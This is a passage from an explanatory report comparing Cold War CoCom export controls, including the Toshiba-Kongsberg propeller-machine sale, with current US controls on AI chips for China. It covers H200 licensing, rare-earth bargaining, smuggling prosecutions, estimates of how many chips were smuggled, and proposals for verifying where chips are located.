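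Export controls may reduce foreign manufacturers' reliance on American technology by giving them a reason to avoid it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the satellite industry, in which American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 under strict controls. Other changes in the industry could explain some of that decline, but it is consistent with GAO's 1979 report that companies were replacing American components to avoid delays.

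Chipmakers cannot replace American technology as easily as satellite manufacturers, who can buy a part from a European supplier. A chip factory would have to replace several kinds of American machine and some of its design software, and its products might get worse. Under the 2024 rule, removing only some of the American technology from a machine is also fairly pointless, since a single chip made with American tools may bring the whole machine under the rule. An allied manufacturer can usually gain more by persuading its own government to adopt a control and win an exemption. Chinese manufacturers don't have that option, so they have the strongest reason to develop machines without any American technology.

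## How licences and exceptions were granted and traded

An embargo blocks less trade the more often governments license the sales it covers. CoCom approved most of the exceptions its members requested, and many requests came from the United States. Since 2025, American officials have also used chip licences and other controls in trade negotiations with China.

### CoCom's weekly exceptions

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it sent the request to CoCom in Paris, where the other members had 18 days to decide and any one of them could block the sale. If they needed longer, they automatically got two more weeks, and the government making the request could then allow further extensions a week at a time.

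In Washington, officials from the State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments reviewed other countries' requests as well as American ones, with advice from the CIA. They considered the item's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. If they disagreed, they passed the request to more senior officials. The United States missed CoCom's deadlines more often than any other member, and some of its export control officials did not know that the deadlines existed.

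*Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

In 1977 CoCom refused 31 requests, fewer than 3 percent of the total, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. The United States made 419 of that year's requests, or 39 percent. CoCom refused no American requests in any of the four years.

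The low refusal rate makes the embargo look weaker than it was, because a government could withdraw a request that was going badly. In 1976, members withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. American requests made up only about $1 million of the withdrawn total. A few large sales may account for most of the $187 million. Some of the most awkward cases bypassed the committee, including Britain's first proposal to sell Harrier jets to China.

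In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let an American company sell a laser with welding equipment to the Zil vehicle factory in the Soviet Union. According to GAO, another member objected because the United States had recently opposed that member's request to sell Zil the same type of equipment. The United States withdrew its request and later licensed the laser without the welding accessories. But the accessories did not need a licence, so Zil may have received them anyway.

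French officials believed commercial rivalry influenced many of CoCom's decisions. They complained that a member would block sales of technology it did not yet have, then change its mind once it had developed the technology itself.

### Three approvals from 1972

President Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972. American licensing officials knew that the White House wanted to use trade, especially in technology, as a tool of its policy towards the Soviet Union. GAO's 1983 review of controversial exports describes three approvals from 1972 in which this policy was a factor.

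One application was for machines that made precision ball bearings, which the Soviet Union needed for both weapons and civilian products. Washington had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961. Every official who reviewed the new application knew that the machines would probably ease Soviet military shortages. Just before Nixon's trip, an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusal, even though there was evidence that several foreign manufacturers sold comparable machines and the United States had recently failed to get CoCom to control them.

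The White House never adopted the recommendation. After Nixon returned, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy the machines elsewhere. Nixon's stated policy ruled out this argument for exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory to compare American and Swiss grinders working side by side, and the two proved equally good in the technician's judgment. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection without considering whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling their grinders. The committee reversed itself with little discussion, and Commerce issued the licences four months after the original recommendation.

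The Swiss visit did provide evidence of foreign availability, but the committee already knew about foreign competitors when it recommended refusal, so Nixon's trip is a more likely explanation for the reversal. *Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies the company as Bryant Grinder and presents the sale as a CoCom exception. But if CoCom did not control the machines, Washington alone made the decision.

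Officials checked foreign availability less carefully for the milling machines that an American company wanted to sell to the Kama River truck factory. The order included three numerically controlled machines and two tracer-controlled ones, which copy the shape of a model. The company supplied a letter about Swiss and West German competition for the tracer machines. A technical review found comparable numerically controlled machines in Europe and noted that CoCom had already let another member sell some. Nobody visited a foreign factory or independently consulted other manufacturers.

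Only the Defense Department's representative seemed to oppose relaxing these controls, and the committee spent more time on what Nixon wanted. He had decided that the United States should join the Kama River project, but the members were unsure whether he meant to include machines embargoed by CoCom. They recommended approval and raised the question with the White House. The company got its licences.

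The third decision concerned technology for making integrated circuits in Poland. In March 1972 Nixon withdrew American objections to other countries' proposals to sell it, although the Defense and Commerce departments opposed this. Allied companies could offer the technology only because Washington had stopped blocking them, so foreign availability was a result of the decision, not a reason for it. GAO does not explain Nixon's choice, but the decision fits his wider policy, and he stopped in Warsaw on his way home from Moscow that spring.

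A foreign company won the contract to move Poland's circuit production from a pilot line to mass production. Poland was to use the circuits in televisions, desk calculators and small computers, but they could also go into military equipment. American officials suspected that the company would include American machines without asking permission to re-export them. Its documents listed only the type and quantity of equipment, and its government had refused to give brand names in earlier cases. The report prepared for Nixon barely mentioned the suspicion. Soon after he approved the sale, visitors from an American semiconductor firm saw equipment in Poland that looked identical to American machines except for the labels. Officials never proved where it came from.

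GAO does not name the seller's country. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, American businessmen in 1979 often cited a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland as an example of lax allied controls. This was probably the same sale. If so, the United States shared the blame, because its president chose not to veto the sale.

### Conditions and concessions

Nixon's officials also tried to get something in return for licences. In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale of 311 gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle factories, after refusing it three times. The first refusal came in a directive that also promised generous trade once relations improved. The State Department later suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The secretary of defense wanted a specific concession first. The Soviet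 government knew what Washington was attempting and publicly rejected it.

The gear-cutting machines were a poor bargaining chip because they were standard equipment for car factories, CoCom did not control them, and other countries could sell similar ones without US approval. GAO could not establish why Nixon finally agreed.

Companies could also bargain over the conditions attached to a licence. In 1975 the United States agreed to let an American manufacturer sell a large computer system to the Kama River factory if the manufacturer's staff reported how the Soviets used it. The company refused to let them collect this information because the Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. The government settled for monthly reports from the factory's representative, which the company had to countersign.

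Once a company has exported technical data, revoking its licence cannot undo the transfer. In mid-1978 the United States licensed a company to give the Soviet Union technical data on protective metal coatings. It suspended the licences in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the company had already handed over all the data. The United States later revoked the licences because the coatings would probably improve military gas turbines. GAO found that officials had used essentially the same information to approve and revoke them.

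### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within the 2023 limits and could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the administration reversed its policy and allowed sales of the H20 and American chip-design software. It reportedly did so in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

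In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China. This was an odd condition for a security control, since the payment does not change what a buyer can do with a chip. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Chinese government then discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, so there was little revenue to share.

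In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The January 2026 rule put the decision into effect through case-by-case licensing and required independent testing of the chips in the United States. A new 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips let the government collect its share when the H200s arrived for testing.

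By May 2026 the United States had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers, according to *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report based on one by Bloomberg. The Pentagon had listed some of these customers among companies it says assist the Chinese military.

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

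By then the Chinese government was limiting H200 sales more tightly than the US government was. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips but still intended to become self-sufficient.

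ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that these chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

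The 20,000 delivered chips are about 7 percent of the number Washington had approved by May. They are still enough for a substantial data centre, with roughly the processing power of Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s. Nvidia did not seem to expect large deliveries soon. In its November forecast for the next quarter, it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

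Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

Other parts of the government wanted tighter controls. BIS announced the rule on remote access that November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The United States was restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad while approving sales of some of those chips to China.

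### Rare earths and the ownership rule

China could also withhold goods. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are important for high-performance magnets.

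In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths, some processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology.

The United States had expanded its own controls a few days earlier, on 30 September, when BIS published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. Until then, a listed manufacturer could often order American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule also added listed owners' shares together, so it covered a company in which two listed firms each held 30 percent. It made less difference to AI chips, because BIS already required licences for sales to companies with a Chinese parent.

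After Trump met President Xi Jinping that autumn, both governments suspended these new controls for a year. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions to the same date, 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) contains the American extension, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the Chinese one as preserving part of the deal between the two presidents. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the state-linked Global Times, reports that officials from both countries had held a trade call three days before. The matching dates are good evidence that the ownership rule was part of the bargain.

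China suspended only some of its controls and still requires licences for the seven rare earths it began controlling in April 2025. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force. China therefore eased its restrictions on civilian buyers and kept them on military ones, while the United States approved chips for some companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

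### Whether to trade controls at all

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that using export controls as bargaining chips undermines the aim of limiting an adversary's military power. If Nvidia's H200 chip helps the Chinese military, it does so whether or not China sells magnets to American factories. Bargaining may also make it harder to convince allies that a control is about security. If Washington asks the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales, a Dutch official could reasonably ask why Nvidia is allowed to sell the H200 to China.

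Similar complaints arose during the Cold War. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to respond to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Companies objected to this "light switch" diplomacy because it made their contracts unreliable, and CoCom's other members did not want the committee to become a political instrument. Trading away controls also rewards retaliation. China's October 2025 restrictions helped it win the suspension of the ownership rule, so it now has a reason to look for other goods to withhold.

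Others see controls as a legitimate tool of foreign policy. Foreign policy was one of the official purposes of controls under the 1979 law, and State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax them to encourage the Soviet Union to agree to arms control. A restriction that a government will never lift gives its target no reason to change its behaviour. Missile manufacturers need rare earths, so a president who relaxes a chip control to obtain them may be exchanging one military interest for another.

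This defence is convincing for controls that a government adopted to gain leverage. It is weaker for a chip that officials restricted because of what a rival could do with it, because officials then need to show that the concession is worth the added danger.

The concessions also differ in whether they can be reversed. Either government can let its suspension expire in January, so suspending the ownership rule in return for suspending the October rare-earth controls is a fairly even trade. But neither government can recover goods that its companies have already shipped. Chinese companies keep their H200s, and American manufacturers can stockpile rare earths while the truce lasts. The chips can keep training and running models for years, whereas each magnet goes into a single missile or motor.

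Beijing's import limits also reduce what Washington can get in return for H200 licences. If China lets in only small numbers of the chips, permission to sell hundreds of thousands more is not much of a concession.

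## How controlled technology reached its target anyway

The Soviet Union and China also obtained technology that no government had knowingly agreed to release. Some sellers exported goods without a licence, while others got one by describing the goods falsely. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, used a false description in the early 1980s to sell the Soviet Union eight machines for making ship propellers. The sale became the best-known breach of the CoCom embargo.

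### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) traces the sale to a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy. The ring told Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A turning propeller changes the pressure of the water around it, which can create bubbles that collapse noisily. Its blades also make a regular beat as they cut through the wake of the hull's fins. More accurately shaped blades can reduce both sounds.

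In early 1980, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were breaking CoCom's rules by selling similar equipment.

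The companies signed five contracts in 1981. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, agreed through its trading subsidiary to supply the computers that would control them. One contract covered the sale of the computers to the Soviet buyer, and another covered their delivery to Toshiba Machine, which would install them before shipment. In the last two, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

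The four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes, coordinated nine axes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

CoCom barred its members from selling the Soviet bloc machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for this simpler machine. MITI alone decided on Japanese export licences, and its inspectors did not question the application. Nobody noticed that the declared model was missing from Toshiba's sales brochures, or that a different machine left the country.

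The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where engineers had installed two by December 1983 and added the others later. In 1983 Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis propeller machines, which it described as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. All four were working in Leningrad by late 1984.

### Discovery and penalties

Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who had managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid for his silence. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the story together from several clues. In one account, these included the discovery that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The Japanese and Pentagon accounts could both be true. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public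 in late April 1987.

Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine on 30 April and arrested two senior officials in May. The government barred the company from trading with 14 communist countries for a year, a penalty worth over $100 million, or about 12 percent of its exports. C. Itoh could not export machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned, although an internal investigation concluded that the corporation had not known what its subsidiary was doing.

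Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its sales manager with giving false information. Prosecutors had investigated eight people but brought no further charges because the two-year time limit for charging export offences ran out in June 1987, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

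Both governments then moved to strengthen their laws. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. The government could now ban offenders from exporting for up to three years instead of one, and these penalties also applied to illegal exports of services. Norway's government proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution, a maximum sentence of five years, and controls on services, technology and goods in transit. It also wanted to be able to prosecute accomplices and people who had merely been negligent.

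Some members of the US Congress wanted to force the president to punish companies like Toshiba. The Reagan administration objected that allies would have less reason to improve their controls if the United States imposed sanctions anyway.

### The effect on Soviet submarines

American politicians blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to hear. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had been able to hear them from 200 miles away before the sale, but only from 10 miles afterwards. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development.

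The dates do not fit the claim that Toshiba's machines made Soviet submarines quiet. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already much quieter than earlier Soviet submarines. Wrubel reports that three newer classes, the Mike, Sierra and Akula, were a hundred times quieter than older ones. But the Soviet Union launched the first Mike and Sierra in mid-1983, before the first Toshiba machines were in place, and the first Akula in 1984. Designers had settled the main features of all three classes years earlier.

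The machines could still have improved the propellers of later submarines, and those of existing submarines too, since a shipyard can replace a propeller. It is hard to judge how much they helped, because French machines may have reached the Soviet Union first. Better propellers also don't quiet a submarine's pumps, gears and turbines, which may be louder than the propeller at low speeds, when few bubbles form.

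American officials were unsure which machines had made submarine propellers. They first suspected the nine-axis machines, but by June 1987 they thought the Soviet Union had used those for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines. If so, the five-axis machines, which mattered most, did not start work until 1984.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, partly because people were counting different things. Modifying American equipment to detect quieter submarines might cost more than $10 billion. Pentagon officials estimated that fully regaining the American lead would cost $25 to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years.

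The estimates also depend on what would have happened without the sale. If Soviet submarines would never have become quieter, the sale caused the whole cost. If they were becoming quieter anyway, it only made the United States spend the money sooner. If the full bill was $30 billion and the government could borrow at 5 percent, paying seven years early would cost about $8.7 billion, and one year early about $1.4 billion. The lower figures are more plausible because quieter submarines had appeared before the machines.

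### The Soviet collection effort

The propeller machines were one purchase in a very large programme. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. About sixty worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred from the embassy in Tokyo.

The CIA's 1982 report, as Wrubel summarises it, describes legal and illegal ways the Soviet Union acquired technology. Soviet officials read published research, attended conferences and bought goods openly. They also used front companies, agents inside Western firms, and businesses willing to break the law for a profit. Some goods arrived legally for civilian use and then went to military factories.

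A 1985 government report described two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, wanted blueprints and single examples of equipment for its designers to study. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services sought manufacturing and test equipment for weapons production lines. The Toshiba sale fits the second programme. The report estimated that up to 5,000 Soviet military research projects had benefited from Western technology.

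Some of the best evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer who passed thousands of documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s under the code name Farewell. The Defense Department later used the documents to estimate how far Soviet collection had reduced the American lead in microelectronics.

In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. Not all of this was stolen, because McMahon included information that the services had acquired "overtly", and a KGB officer could legally buy a technical manual. He was also counting items, so a manual could count as much as a machine. The figure shows how central the intelligence services were, but not how much of the technology CoCom could have stopped.

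CoCom had a system for tracking goods between countries. A buyer's government could certify that the goods were coming in, confirm that they had arrived, and promise that nobody would re-export them without permission. But Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were outside CoCom, and the Soviet Union obtained embargoed goods through all three. CoCom could do little to investigate such routes itself, with a staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of around $500,000. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

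CoCom members also evaded the embargo. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington first refused, then supported the sale because France was already supplying similar presses. Investigators found that the French had never asked CoCom's permission. France would not admit to the sales, so CoCom had no official evidence that similar presses were available elsewhere and rejected Cyril Bath's application.

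### Chip smuggling in court

Chip smugglers also use front companies, false paperwork and third countries. Until November 2026, exporters could generally send advanced chips from the United States to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so officials had no application to examine.

Prosecutors have described several large schemes, although many of the accusations have yet to come to trial:

| Case | Alleged shipments | Transit | Proceedings |
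|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100s, plus 50 H200s that agents stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Singapore, Hong Kong | Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of it sent on to China | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large, one added in December 2026 |
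| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers with B300 chips | Not specified | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives the Tampa quantities. The company involved had presented itself as an estate agency. The Houston prosecutor called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case (KEDT, 2025). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors said Hsu's business had received more than $50 million from China to fund the purchases.

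The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors accused one of its founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in Taiwan and a broker, of selling servers to a Southeast Asian company that secretly passed many of them to China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, servers worth at least $510 million were diverted within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone.

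The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors asked, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They accused him of financing servers for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and of arranging the servers' shipment to China. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports an allegation that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

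Investigators have often been slow to discover these schemes, typically reconstructing them from shipping and payment records months or years later. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper proposing a way to track chips, describes a Los Angeles case in which the alleged exports continued from October 2022 to July 2025.

### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

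Epoch AI reached this result in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. If all the allegations were true and investigators had found half of the smuggled chips, the total would be 600,000. If they had found a quarter, it would be 1.2 million. After both adjustments, the central estimate by this method was 530,000.

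In its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sold, then allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a central estimate of 700,000.

The weakest part of the first method is the detection rate, the share of chip smuggling that comes to light. Nobody knows this share, so Epoch AI relied partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions come from two cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, separate from the Super Micro case. The December indictment connects the two cases, so some chips may have been counted twice.

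Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Its researchers found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

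Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries often classify goods differently, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Still, the gap is large, and it covers only the route through Malaysia.

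All these figures are uncertain, but smuggling has probably supplied far more computing power than the recent licences. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in August 2026 equal about 3 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power.

### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates don't include Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. This use was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, so prosecutors had little reason to investigate it and the court cases don't show its scale. A Chinese company that could rent a data centre in Malaysia had less need to smuggle the chips out of it.

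Outsiders can find it difficult to tell renting from smuggling. A Southeast Asian cloud company with many Chinese customers has a good reason to buy thousands of chips. Its order looks the same whether it installs all the chips where the seller expects and rents them out, or sends some to China. Megaspeed's purchases alone therefore did not show that it was diverting chips.

The American government also had no general way to find out who was renting computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China is using computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that the chip controls depend on checking users after a sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

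### What is easy to hide

The companies that supplied Toshiba's 220-tonne milling machines to Leningrad had licences for them, so they only had to hide what the machines could do. No official compared the machine on the dock with the one on the permit. The machines themselves seem much harder to hide than AI chips, because they needed ships, cranes, a suitable building and foreign engineers. Japanese and Norwegian specialists made six trips to Leningrad over eighteen months to install the first four, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times.

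Because the machines had to be installed, many people knew where they were and what they were for. This made the secret hard to keep, and one of those people eventually wrote to CoCom. By then the shipyard had been using the first machines for two years, and the allies could still withhold only spare parts and service.

A few AI chips fit in a suitcase, and Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six A100s. But if all 660,000 H100-equivalents were H100s in eight-chip servers, smugglers would have moved 82,500 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh nearly 11,000 tonnes in total, as much as 49 of Toshiba's largest machines.

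AI chips are easier to smuggle than the propeller machines because a buyer can divide an order among many shipments and intermediaries. Seizing one machine would have stopped a quarter of the first sale, whereas seizing 50 chips barely affects a buyer who wants thousands. The chips are also interchangeable, so the buyer can order replacements from another seller. They are also resold repeatedly, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

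A rented computing service leaves nothing for customs officers to inspect. The evidence is in contracts, payments and network records, mostly held by the company selling the service. But that company can cut off a customer immediately, while nobody can recall a chip already in Shenzhen or a milling machine already in Leningrad.

### Finding the chips

BIS has to police all this with limited staff and old technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) doubt that this would be enough and propose that exporters and independent auditors do more of the checking.

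They rate checks on export documents as the least effective way to locate chips, since smugglers can forge paperwork. They rate visits to data centres much higher, but visits are expensive, and the dummy servers show that inspectors can be fooled. Inspectors should therefore compare serial numbers with official records and test whether the equipment works. BIS could also ask owners at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips, which an owner who had sent them to China would struggle to do.

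A cheaper method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known location sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip cannot be further away than

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply four milliseconds later, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, a range that includes the data centres of southern Malaysia. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. The owner could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer.

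The chip must be able to prove that the reply is its own, using a secret key that nobody can copy. The method also cannot locate chips that are switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, where smugglers often divert them. It would reveal a problem only when a chip failed to answer from where it was supposed to be.

A chip's location also would not reveal who was using it. For rented computing, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer, but they expect this to be only moderately effective. Chinese companies can rent through foreign intermediaries, so an auditor would still have to find out who was behind each customer, much as BIS already must for buyers of the chips themselves.

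## Whether the controls held back the Soviet Union and China

An embargo that leaks can still slow a country down. Measuring by how much requires knowing what the Soviet Union would have achieved without CoCom, or what China would have achieved without chip controls. Nobody can observe either case, so every estimate depends partly on a guess.

The answer also depends on whether the controls were meant to stop a rival from ever acquiring a capability, to delay it, or to make it pay more. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that CoCom clearly failed if its goal was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. It is harder to judge whether CoCom helped the West stay ahead in military technology. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Merton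 quotes a stricter test that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1958, which was that controls should weaken the other country enough to justify the losses to the country that imposes them, including any loss of military strength. A control that delayed a rival for years could still be a mistake if those losses were too large.

Most of the published figures also give the size of a lead without showing how much of it the controls produced. Suppose that Soviet factories were five years behind American ones. The embargo gained the United States one year if they would otherwise have been four years behind, and nothing if they would have been five years behind anyway.

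### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The economist Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay it. Hanson did not put a number on the delay. American officials did produce numbers, mostly for electronics:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Period | American lead |
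|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Microelectronics | Mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
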